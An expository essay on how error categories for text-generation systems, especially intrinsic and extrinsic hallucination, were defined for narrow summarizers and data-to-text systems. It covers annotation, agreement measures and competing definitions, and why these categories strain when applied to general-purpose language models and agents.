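# Why error categories from narrow language systems break down for general-purpose models

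## What error categories are for, and the systems they were first made for

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that builds software to write text, such as summaries, translations, reports and replies. Researchers sort the software's mistakes into error categories such as "wrong number", "wrong name" or "repetition". The best-known category is hallucination, meaning fluent output that isn't supported by whatever the reader checks it against. Much of this vocabulary dates from about 2015 to 2021, when a typical system performed a single task and a researcher could compare its output directly with its input.

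### One task, one source, one short text

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) described a summarizer typical of the period. It condensed news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to a few sentences and could do nothing else. Its training set held 287,226 articles, each with a summary. The program read only the first 400 tokens of an article (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and wrote at most 120. The basic network had about 21.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned even its representations of words from those articles alone. Any mistake such a system made was about an article that anyone could read in a few minutes.

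Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, set a similar task for tables. Systems were given each basketball game's statistics, some 628 records, and had to write a report of a few hundred words. The researchers chose the task partly because such reports mainly convey what is in the table, so it is fair to judge them by their fidelity to it.

A system's *source* is the text or data that it receives and that its output should convey. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared what counts as the source in different tasks. In summarization it is the document, in data-to-text generation it is a table or other non-linguistic data, and in dialogue it is the conversation so far, sometimes with a few sentences of background knowledge. Question answering already fitted this definition badly, because researchers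 working on it mostly treated knowledge of the world as the source.

### Marking spans

To find out what a system got wrong, people read its output, mark each faulty stretch of words (a *span*), and label the error. This process is called *annotation*. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, applied it to computer-written basketball reports. Their example report gives the Memphis Grizzlies' record as 5-2, which is a number error because the 2 should be a 0. It also says the game was on a Monday, when it was on a Wednesday. This is a name error because the guidelines count days of the week as names. Finally, the report says Isaiah Thomas added 15 points, directly after a sentence about the points Marc Gasol scored for the Grizzlies. This is a context error because it wrongly implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when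 he played for the other team, the Phoenix Suns.

This work is slow. Of the eighteen crowd workers who tried the qualifying exercise, three ended up doing the job. A 300-word story cost about $30 and took half an hour of an experimenter's time.

Translation researchers use a more elaborate scheme. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators identify up to five errors in each segment of a document and give each error a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and a severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to annotate.

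Annotators still work this way. For *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), professionals marked spans in long web texts in two independent rounds. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), human annotators and four language models, including GPT-5.2, marked spans and gave each one a label and a severity.

### Four jobs

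All this effort is worthwhile only if the labels are useful afterwards. An error category is meant to let different people count the same thing, and to help them find its cause, choose a remedy, and compare systems.

The first use of error categories is to count errors. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) make countability part of their definition of an error. Thomson and Reiter's workers found 418 errors in 21 stories, about 20 per story: 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words, and the rest in smaller groups, including 21 cases without a majority label. They counted anything that was false about the actual game, whether or not the system's input table covered it.

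Such totals depend on the annotation rules as well as the texts. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points with 1 rebound, Solomon Hill scored 30 with 6, and the system writes that Williams scored 30 with 6. This could count as two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, so they would count one wrong name.

Once people count errors the same way, they can compare systems in more detail than a single quality score allows. Of the three basketball systems that Thomson and Reiter examined, one made fewer errors per story than the others (15.0 against 20.3 and 20.9) but more context errors (1.6 against 0.4 and 0.7). They warn that the comparison is loose because each system wrote about different games. The translation study allows a firmer comparison because every translator annotated all ten versions of the same documents.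 Humans wrote three of the ten English-to-German versions. The original evaluation, in which raters gave scores between 0 and 100, ranked one of these human translations last. When Freitag and colleagues added up weighted errors instead, it came third, behind the other two human versions.

For a category that led to a remedy, the summarizer is a good case. See and colleagues named two faults in existing systems, wrong details and repetition, and built a part for each. Against wrong details they added a switch. At every step the network computes a probability *p* of generating a word from its fixed vocabulary, and leaves 1 − *p* for copying a word straight out of the article, so that a rare surname can reach the summary intact. Against repetition they kept a running total of the attention that each word of the article had already received, attention being the weight the network puts on a word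 when choosing what to write next. Training then penalized going back to the same place. The two parts added 1,153 and 512 parameters, next to nothing. The score for word overlap with the dataset's own summaries rose from 31.3 to 36.4 with copying, and to 39.5 with both. (Overlap of wording is only indirect evidence that the details became more accurate.)

Error categories are least useful for identifying causes. Van Miltenburg and colleagues hold that nobody can reliably tell from the output alone how an error came about. In their example, a player scored three goals in a match but the data record one, so even a flawless system would write a false report. They distrust the labels "hallucination" and "omission" for the same reason. Both describe what the system did, but the annotator has seen only the text. The cause was at least easier to infer with a narrow system, because it lay in the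 source, in the training pairs, or in a small network that its builders could alter and retrain within a week.

In practice, few researchers categorized errors. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had meant to write a general taxonomy of errors from the published literature, but found it impossible. At three conferences between 2010 and 2020, they counted 71 papers whose main contribution included a text-producing system, and only five of those papers contained an error analysis.

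### How far annotators agree

Counting presupposes that two people looking at the same span would give it the same label. The usual test is *kappa*, a measure of agreement that discounts what luck would produce. For two annotators, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, in his or her usual proportions.

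Suppose two annotators label each of 200 faulty spans as either *intrinsic*, for an error that misuses material from the source, or *extrinsic*, for one that brings in material from outside it. Each annotator calls 150 of the spans (75%) extrinsic. They agree on 170 (85%), with both choosing extrinsic for 135 and intrinsic for 35. By chance alone, both would choose extrinsic for 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the spans and intrinsic for 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, for a total of 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.625) / 0.375 = 0.6. This means that the annotators reached 45 of the 75 possible agreements beyond the 125 expected by chance.

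An agreement of 85% sounds much better than a kappa of 0.6. Kappa is lower here partly because the annotators used one label much more often than the other. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.7. Real labels can be this lopsided. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), annotators sorted spans into these two types and marked 530 as intrinsic and 1,520 as extrinsic in the output of the paper's best summarizer, so about 74% were extrinsic.

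By the rule of thumb in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, so the worked case is on the border. These cut-offs are conventions, and the second decimal place deserves little weight. Maynez and colleagues report values between 0.67 and 0.73, depending on the system, and Thomson and Reiter report 0.79 for their six categories. Both used a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

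Agreement is harder to measure for spans because annotators also disagree about where a span begins. One highlights "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics". *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) points out that span-marking tasks lack an appropriate chance-corrected measure. Maynez and colleagues worked around this by comparing labels word by word, while Thomson and Reiter standardized the boundaries by hand. Kappa is also relevant to only one of the four jobs, since two people can agree perfectly on a label that doesn't identify a cause or suggest a remedy.

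### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose model is a language model that performs many tasks on instruction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the 2017 summarizer. Until then, a new task had usually required a new dataset of thousands of labelled examples. Users could give GPT-3 a task by typing an instruction, sometimes with 10 to 100 worked examples, without training it further. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) trained one model on more than 60 datasets reworded as instructions, which improved its results on types of task absent from that training.

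A model can also fail by not following the instruction. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and receives the reply that the capital of France is Paris. Because the reply is fluent and true, an annotator with a list of wrong numbers and wrong names would find nothing to highlight.

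Such a model also stores facts in its weights from training on very large amounts of text, and it can reproduce them without consulting a document. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls the test for this closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only a question. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3, given only an instruction, answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly in this way. This ability drops sharply when facts are kept out of the training text. For *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), researchers anonymized the training text, and their 3-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% on a closed-book test of factual recall, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on ordinary text.

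With retrieval, the model again works from a document, because the system searches a collection of texts and passes what it finds to the model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) presents this as a way around the limits of stored knowledge, since people can inspect the retrieved text and replace it when facts change. But the passage may conflict with what is stored in the model's weights. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes a test with a false answer, "Milan", planted in the context. The model studied sometimes answered "Milan", relying on the passage, and sometimes gave the true answer, relying on its weights. A reply of "Milan" would be faithful to the passage but false about the world. A long conversation adds another complication, because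 the input includes everything said earlier, some of which the user may since have corrected.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and reading the results before it takes the next step. The full record of its steps on one task is a *run*. Suppose an agent is told to cancel a hotel booking. It searches the user's mailbox, opens the wrong confirmation, cancels that booking, and reports that the cancellation went through. Its one-sentence report is literally true. The mistake happened several steps earlier, when the agent opened the wrong email, and it leaves the user without a hotel room.

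Researchers have applied the terms for summarizers' errors to these newer systems, often word for word. The question is whether people can still use each category to count errors, whether they can use it to compare systems, and whether it still helps them find a cause or a remedy.

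## Intrinsic and extrinsic errors in summarization

Later researchers borrowed the terms intrinsic and extrinsic from a summarization study by Maynez and colleagues, who defined a hallucination as any span of a summary that the source document doesn't support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document don't count. Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations by where the material came from: intrinsic ones misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones bring in material from outside it. Two years later, Ji and colleagues instead based the distinction on whether the source contradicts the claim.

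### One article, several summaries

Maynez and colleagues illustrate the two types with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. It doesn't give the year of the election.

One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor but does not suggest that he had held it, so this is an intrinsic hallucination. Another system's summary described Goldsmith as a former mayoral candidate when he was a current one, which is intrinsic for the same reason.

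A third system announced the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions UKIP, a rival party, but "Nigel" is extrinsic because it doesn't appear there. A fourth summary put the election in 2016. The year is also extrinsic because it isn't in the article, but it is correct and matches the BBC journalist's summary. The extrinsic category therefore included both a wrong name and a correct date from the start. Annotators could apply it using only the article, without knowing about London politics.

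### The suspected causes

Maynez and colleagues also guessed which part of the system caused each type of error. A summarizer of this kind has an encoder, which turns the document into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which writes the summary word by word from that representation and the words already written. They suspected that a poor representation of the document leads to intrinsic hallucinations, because the system then fails at inferences that draw on several sentences and may attach an office to the wrong politician. They suspected that extrinsic hallucinations come from a decoder that gets too little information from the document and so behaves like an open-ended language model, a program that continues a text with whatever is likely to come next. "Nigel" fits this explanation well. Nigel Farage led UKIP at the time, so his first name had probably followed "UKIP leader"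 many times in the BBC news used to train the system.

Training makes extrinsic errors more likely. Summarization systems learn by raising the probability of each word in a human-written summary. If that summary contains a fact missing from the article, training rewards the system for writing something the article doesn't support.

The study offers only weak evidence for these guesses. The copying network of See and colleagues had the most summaries with intrinsic hallucinations and the fewest with extrinsic ones, as one would expect from a system that has the right words but doesn't infer how they relate. But the four systems didn't differ significantly in intrinsic hallucinations, and the copying network's extrinsic spans were longer than those of the best system, so it produced more extrinsic words in total than that system did (12,075 against 9,302).

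A more direct test came from Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They studied BART, a network that its makers had first trained on a large body of general text (this first stage is called *pretraining*) and then on summaries. For each word of a summary, they compared the full system's probabilities with those from two versions that received no article. One was the pretrained network before it had learned to summarize, and the other was the finished summarizer with the article removed. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* as

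D = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all. If both versions without the article came within 0.5 of the full system, Xu and Durrett classed the word choice as one that a plain language model could have made.

On BBC articles, 17.6% of word choices were of this kind, while 69.6% clearly depended on the article. This suggests that the decoder sometimes works like an open-ended language model, though Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the full system might reach the same words by another route. About half of the 17.6% were prepositions and determiners such as "for" and "the". Others completed a familiar name, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq" in a summary of another article about the same mayoral race. "Khan" was the right word, and the article mentioned him. The mechanism that Maynez and colleagues suspected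 behind extrinsic hallucinations is therefore also at work in ordinary, correct text, so finding it doesn't show that an error has occurred.

### What the annotators found

For the main study, Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and paired each with its human summary and one summary from each of four systems, making 2,500 pairs.

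Besides the copying network, the systems were a convolutional network and two Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The two Transformers were the same size. One started from random weights and was trained only on the BBC articles and their summaries. The other started from the weights of BERT, a language model already trained on much more text.

For each pair, three trained annotators marked the unsupported spans and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each machine summary with a marked span was true. Agreement (kappa) was 0.88 to 0.91 in this round, well above the 0.67 to 0.73 for the span labels. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the second task required only one verdict on a whole sentence, but the annotators evidently found it fairly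 easy to agree on what was true.

The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer or system.

| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either type | Faithful | Extrinsic and true | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.2 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.0 | 26.9 |
| Transformer, random start | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 3.4 | 25.3 |
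| Transformer, BERT start | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 6.6 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not checked | not checked |

A summary counts as intrinsic or extrinsic if it contains at least one word that all three annotators gave that label. Some summaries contain both types, so the first two columns add up to more than the third. The second round covered the 1,869 of 2,000 machine summaries that had a marked span, but only about 1,530 contained a word on which all three annotators agreed.

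### Why most of the human summaries counted as hallucinated

By this count, 76.9% of the summaries by BBC journalists contained a hallucination, a higher share than for the copying network or the better Transformer. As far as anyone knows, the journalists hadn't invented anything, though Maynez and colleagues presumed the human summaries were true and didn't check them. The figure is high because of how the XSum dataset was built. It treats the opening sentence of a BBC article, which introduces the story, as the summary and the remaining text as the document. A journalist who has given a person's full name or the year in the opening sentence has no reason to repeat it, so the document often lacks it.

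Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, went through the same 500 human summaries and found extrinsic names in 35.9% of them and extrinsic numbers or quantities in 18.2%.

Even an intrinsic hallucination in a journalist's summary can be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary is right, but has combined two things from the article in a way the article doesn't support.

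This makes systems hard to compare. Ranked by the share of faithful summaries, the journalists come third out of five, behind two machines. Ranked by intrinsic hallucinations alone, they come first, with 7.4% against 16.9% for the best machine, a statistically significant difference. The intrinsic count therefore reflects how careful a writer is better than the extrinsic count, which puts the journalists last. The same bias persists in newer comparisons. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human writers more often add outside material as deliberate context, while models more often make it up, so checking against the source alone penalizes the humans more.

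The training data also affected which errors models made. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) sorted errors in two datasets by the origin definition. In BART's summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. Only 14% of the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the human summaries stay much closer to the text, contained any error, and most of those errors were intrinsic. The second set came from a mixture of other systems, so the comparison isn't controlled.

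In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) kept the number of BBC training examples at 50,000 and varied the share whose human summary contained a name missing from the article. As that share rose, an automatic classifier labelled a smaller proportion of the names in the system's output as true, while the standard score for word overlap with the human summary went up. A high rate of extrinsic errors could therefore come from the training pairs rather than a defect in the decoder. The mix of error types also changes over time. In the better models' summaries that *HALoGEN* (2025) examined, 83% of the hallucinations were intrinsic.

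### "Extrinsic" as a sign of falsehood

Unlike the journalists' additions, which were presumably true, the machines' additions were mostly false. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. For the best system, the Transformer initialized from BERT, 64.1% of summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination and 6.6% contained one but were still true, so about one in ten summaries with extrinsic material were true. For the other three systems, that proportion was between 3.5% and 7%. Across all four it was 6.4%, which leaves about 94% that annotators didn't accept as true. (One passage in the paper gives the 6.6% as a share of hallucinations, but the full results show that it is a share of all 500 summaries.)

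The real error rate for individual additions was probably lower. Annotators judged whole sentences, so one wrong name made a summary false even if everything else was correct. The summary with the correct year 2016, for instance, also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", and no Conservative member of parliament had that name. A summary also counted as true only if all three annotators voted that it was. It is impossible to tell from these labels how many of the additions would have passed if annotators had checked them one by one.

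Still, in 2020 a machine summary labeled "extrinsic" very probably contained something false, which made the label more useful than its definition would suggest. An annotator could get a fairly good warning of falsehood by comparing the summary with one article, without looking anything up. Choosing summaries that agreed with the source also favored true ones, because so little of what the systems added was true. When Maynez and colleagues used a program to pick, from the four systems' summaries of each article, the one that the article most probably implied, the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% to 31.5%. The share that was faithful or true rose almost as much, from 34.7% to 38.6%.

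But the origin definition concerns only where material came from, so extrinsic material can be true. Whether it is true depends on what the system can draw on beyond the article, and three of the four systems had very little. They had learned everything from about 204,000 BBC articles and their opening sentences. If a summary needed a first name or a date that the article didn't supply, they could only produce one that often appeared in similar sentences.

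Pretraining barely changed how often a Transformer added information that wasn't in the article, but it made the added information more likely to be true. The two Transformers were nearly identical in design, but one started from random weights and the other from BERT. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 68.1% of summaries from the random start and 64.1% from the BERT start. Of the summaries with these hallucinations, annotators judged 5% true for the first model and 10% for the second. The numbers are small (17 summaries against 33), though Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to the text that BERT had learned from.

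Maynez and colleagues didn't regard extrinsic material as wrong in itself. They wrote that hallucinations "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries", provided the result is true given the document and relevant background knowledge. They argued that people naturally draw on what they already know when they summarize a text, and that readers often want them to. For example, a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience. They acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this. Some wanted summaries to contain nothing beyond the document, so they counted every extrinsic span as an error, even if it was true.

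### When more of the additions were true

A year later, it was no longer safe to assume that extrinsic additions were false. Cao and colleagues took 800 summaries that BART had written of BBC articles and checked all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in them. The article supported 1,921 of these, and another 55 were intrinsic hallucinations. The remaining 862 were extrinsic, of which 441 were true and 421 were not. One of the true extrinsic additions helped the reader by identifying a "Mr Juncker" in the article as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Another extrinsic addition wrongly placed the 2014 Sydney siege at the "Waverley cafe".

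Of the extrinsic items in these summaries, 51% were true, so deleting them all would have removed more true items than false ones. The true share may be higher, because the annotators counted an item as false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the figure of about 6% that Maynez and colleagues reported a year earlier. Cao and colleagues judged single items, while Maynez and colleagues judged whole sentences and counted a sentence with one true addition and one false one as false. The direction of the change agrees with the comparison of the two Transformers, but its size is unknown.

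Cao and colleagues also tested the old rule. A program that labeled every item missing from the article as false classified 81.3% of the items in their test set correctly as true or false. Their own method reached 91%. It hid one item in a summary and used two language models to estimate that item's probability, one with access to the article and one without. It then classified the item using both probabilities and whether the item appeared in the article. Given the article, the average probability was 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones. But the method still often confused the two. When it sorted items into supported, true additions and false additions, only 61% of the items it labeled true additions were correct.

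Removing extrinsic material was no longer a reliable way to remove falsehoods. Chen and colleagues built a program that looked for names and numbers in a summary that weren't in the article, and replaced them with items of the same kind from the article if a second program ranked the result higher. It changed 13.3% of BART's summaries. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, and the share of faithful summaries rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. But the share with intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. In one case BART had written that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, died at the age of 87. The age wasn't in the article, so the program replaced it with 39, a number that was. Kohl did die at 87, so the change replaced a true extrinsic statement with an intrinsic error.

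Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, dealt with the problem by changing the labels. Their annotators marked outside material as "world knowledge" if Wikipedia confirmed it and as an extrinsic error otherwise. By this stricter standard, 58.7% of BART's summaries of BBC articles still contained at least one extrinsic error, as did 44% of those by PEGASUS, a newer system trained on more text. Because the extrinsic label now covers only material that annotators couldn't confirm, it no longer depends on how much a system has learned.

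The drawback is that annotators must look things up and decide what counts as outside knowledge. In one of Cao and Wang's examples, the article mentions the city of Quetta and the summary mentions Pakistan. Their guidelines class "Pakistan" as world knowledge, but an annotator working for Maynez and colleagues might have called it an inference from the document and marked nothing. Borderline cases like this may partly explain why kappa was only 0.35 for the BBC summaries and 0.45 for the CNN and Daily Mail ones.

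## How the definition moved from origin to contradiction

In their 2022 survey of hallucination, Ji and colleagues kept the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefined them. They defined hallucination in general as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. Under this *contradiction definition*, the category no longer depends on whether the material in a claim came from the source.

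Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the real world). If a model reproduces a real person's phone number from its training data, they count this as a hallucination because the number wasn't in the source.

They credited their two categories to earlier work, including the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues. The new test had appeared a year before their survey, in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021). There, Huang, Feng and colleagues called an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if it is "neutral" to the source, and they too treated the categories as existing ones. "Neutral" is a term from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Supported, intrinsic and extrinsic claims correspond to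 these three answers. That may be part of the definition's appeal, since researchers were already using natural language inference programs to check summaries.

### Relabelling the old examples

Neither survey relabelled the London mayor summaries from 2020. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" was intrinsic by the origin definition, but it is arguably extrinsic by the contradiction definition, because Khan could have held the office before Boris Johnson, the current mayor in the article. Maynez and colleagues wrote only that the article doesn't confirm the claim.

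If every omission from a source counted as a contradiction, every unsupported claim would contradict the source, and the extrinsic category would be empty. This rule is the closed-world assumption, which *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes as treating any statement missing from a knowledge base as false. One could still argue that some omissions count against a claim, since an article about a mayoral race would surely mention it if a leading candidate had once been mayor.

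Other examples move in the opposite direction:

| Output | Source | Origin definition | Contradiction definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" | Khan is a likely candidate; Johnson is the current mayor | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| The London election is in "2016" | Gives no year | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| The first Ebola vaccine was approved in "2021" | It was approved in 2019 | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
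| The Pickwick Hotel is in a "high" price range | Its price range is moderate | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |

Maynez and colleagues supplied the origin labels in the first two rows, and Ji and colleagues supplied the contradiction labels in the last two. The other four labels come from applying each definition to the other group's examples. Three of the four outputs change category depending on which definition is used.

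Both surveys also contain examples that fit the old definition better than their own. The 2021 survey uses the source "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football." and labels the output "Jenny likes playing football" an intrinsic error. But Jenny may like both, so the source doesn't contradict the output. Ji and colleagues give a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, which a system translated as "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore". They call this error intrinsic. The translation is very poor, but both sentences could be true.

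Even recognizing a contradiction can take outside knowledge. In another of the 2021 survey's examples, an article reports an earthquake north of Lucca, and a summary places it in central Italy. The survey calls "central" a contradiction of "north". Yet Lucca is in Tuscany, which Italy's statistics office groups with central Italy, so the summary may well be right.

The new definition has a clear advantage. If the source is accurate, an intrinsic error is now always false, whereas under the origin definition it could be true, as in the "President Obama" example.

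However, the label is now a weaker clue to the cause of a mistake. Suppose a summarizer writes the wrong year because that year was common in its training texts. The mistake is intrinsic if the article gives the correct year and extrinsic if it gives no year, even though the system produced it the same way. Because the label depends on what the article says, converting the 2020 counts to the new definition requires rereading the articles.

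The two definitions have coexisted ever since. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combined them by defining an intrinsic error as one that misrepresents words from the source, and an extrinsic error as one that introduces words that aren't in the source and that the source can't verify. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) kept the origin definition and had annotators check any outside material against the web and label it accurate, no longer accurate, or unverifiable. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026), people compared pairs of answers and picked the "more logically inconsistent" one as the worse case of intrinsic hallucination and the one "more detached from the prompt" as the worse case of extrinsic hallucination.

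Researchers can't simply pool rates from such studies. *LAAF* (2026), which proposes an accountability framework for language-model applications, gives no overall frequency for its types of hallucination because the underlying studies use incompatible definitions, prompts and subject areas.

### Input and output as logical statements

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, tried to make the categories exact by treating a system's input and output as logical statements. One statement follows from another if the first can't be false while the second is true. The input in his main example has three parts: x is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its prices are low. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" is a good output because it and the input each follow from the other.

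Van Deemter then took four imperfect outputs and asked how three existing schemes would label them. The first scheme, from *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020), defines a hallucination as output that doesn't follow from the input, and an omission as input that doesn't follow from the output. The second scheme is the contradiction definition. The third is the list Thomson and Reiter used for basketball reports: wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, context error, not checkable and other.

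| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter | Van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No label | No label | 1: too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Wrong word, or not checkable | 2: too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Wrong word | 3a: independent |
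| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | No label, or wrong name | 3b: contradictory |

Each scheme merges cases that differ. Dušek and Kasner's labels are the same for the vegetarian restaurant and the Norwegian one, although only the first description could be true if the input is correct. The contradiction definition gives the second and third outputs the same label, although the third also omits the price and the cuisine.

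The labels in Thomson and Reiter's column are the least certain, and van Deemter gives alternatives for two of them. Thomson and Reiter check reports against the real world, so whether "veggie" is an error for them also depends on what the restaurant serves.

Van Deemter's own classes combine the first two schemes. If *I* is the input, *O* is the output, and *I* ⊨ *O* means that *O* follows from *I*, the classes are:

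- Class 0: *I* ⊨ *O* and *O* ⊨ *I*. Input and output match.
- Class 1: *I* ⊨ *O*, but not *O* ⊨ *I*. The output is too weak.
- Class 2: *O* ⊨ *I*, but not *I* ⊨ *O*. The output is too strong.
- Class 3a: neither follows from the other, but both could be true. They are independent.
- Class 3b: neither follows from the other, and *I* ⊨ not-*O*. They contradict each other.

Classes 1 and 2 each have a special case. An output can be so weak that it is true of everything ("x is Italian or not"), or so strong that it contradicts itself ("x is a veggie steak restaurant").

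The classes also apply to numbers. If the input gives the temperature as above 22 °C, then "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is independent and "below 22" is contradictory.

Ji and colleagues' intrinsic category is class 3b, and their extrinsic category covers classes 2 and 3a. The classification does not depend on the origin of the material. "Norwegian" and "veggie" are both absent from the input, so both would be extrinsic by the 2020 definition, but they fall into different classes here.

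Van Deemter acknowledges that the analysis doesn't measure how much an output adds or leaves out, and that it ignores the topic. "The cat is on the mat" is in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant", because both are independent of the input.

Length is also a problem, because one detail that contradicts the data puts a whole 300-word report in class 3b. Checking each sentence separately would locate the mistake, but a single sentence almost never implies the entire input, so nearly every correct sentence would count as too weak.

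### Having a program decide

Applying these classes to thousands of texts requires a program that can check whether one text follows from another. Dušek and Kasner used a language model trained for natural language inference. They turned each input fact into a simple sentence and recorded an omission if that sentence didn't follow from the output. Then they joined all the facts and recorded a hallucination if the output didn't follow from them.

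On short restaurant descriptions, this method and a hand-written checking script chose the same label (correct, omission, hallucination, or both errors) 91% of the time. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 of the disagreements and found that their method had been right in 45.

They needed to know only whether one text followed from another. Telling a contradiction from a neutral statement is harder, as their example shows. The input describes Blue Spice as a pub by the riverside, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The program correctly detected that the output leaves out the pub and adds the children. But it gave a probability of 0.72 that the facts contradicted the output, and only 0.17 that they were neutral. A riverside pub may well admit children, so the addition is extrinsic by the contradiction definition, but using the most probable answer as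 the label would make it intrinsic. Ji and colleagues report that existing automatic measures for summaries don't separate the two types because they are hard to distinguish automatically.

### Omissions, vague words and likely guesses

A test for contradiction can't detect omissions, which matters most when the missing words limited a claim. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes finance texts designed to provoke such mistakes. In one, adoption of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in the third quarter of 2025. A summarizer might drop the qualifiers and write "digital advisory adoption rose 12%". The source neither supports nor contradicts this broader claim, so it counts as extrinsic under the contradiction definition, even though all its content came from the source.

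Some researchers therefore score omissions separately. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a language model judged answers about patient records using three yes-or-no questions about hallucination, omission and incompleteness. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) checks the reasoning of models that design software from written requirements, both for elements that the requirements don't justify and for content that the models left out.

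Vague words cause a different problem. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C, and suspects that current programs can't settle such questions. Dušek and Kasner's program rejected "cheap" as a description of a restaurant with prices under £20.

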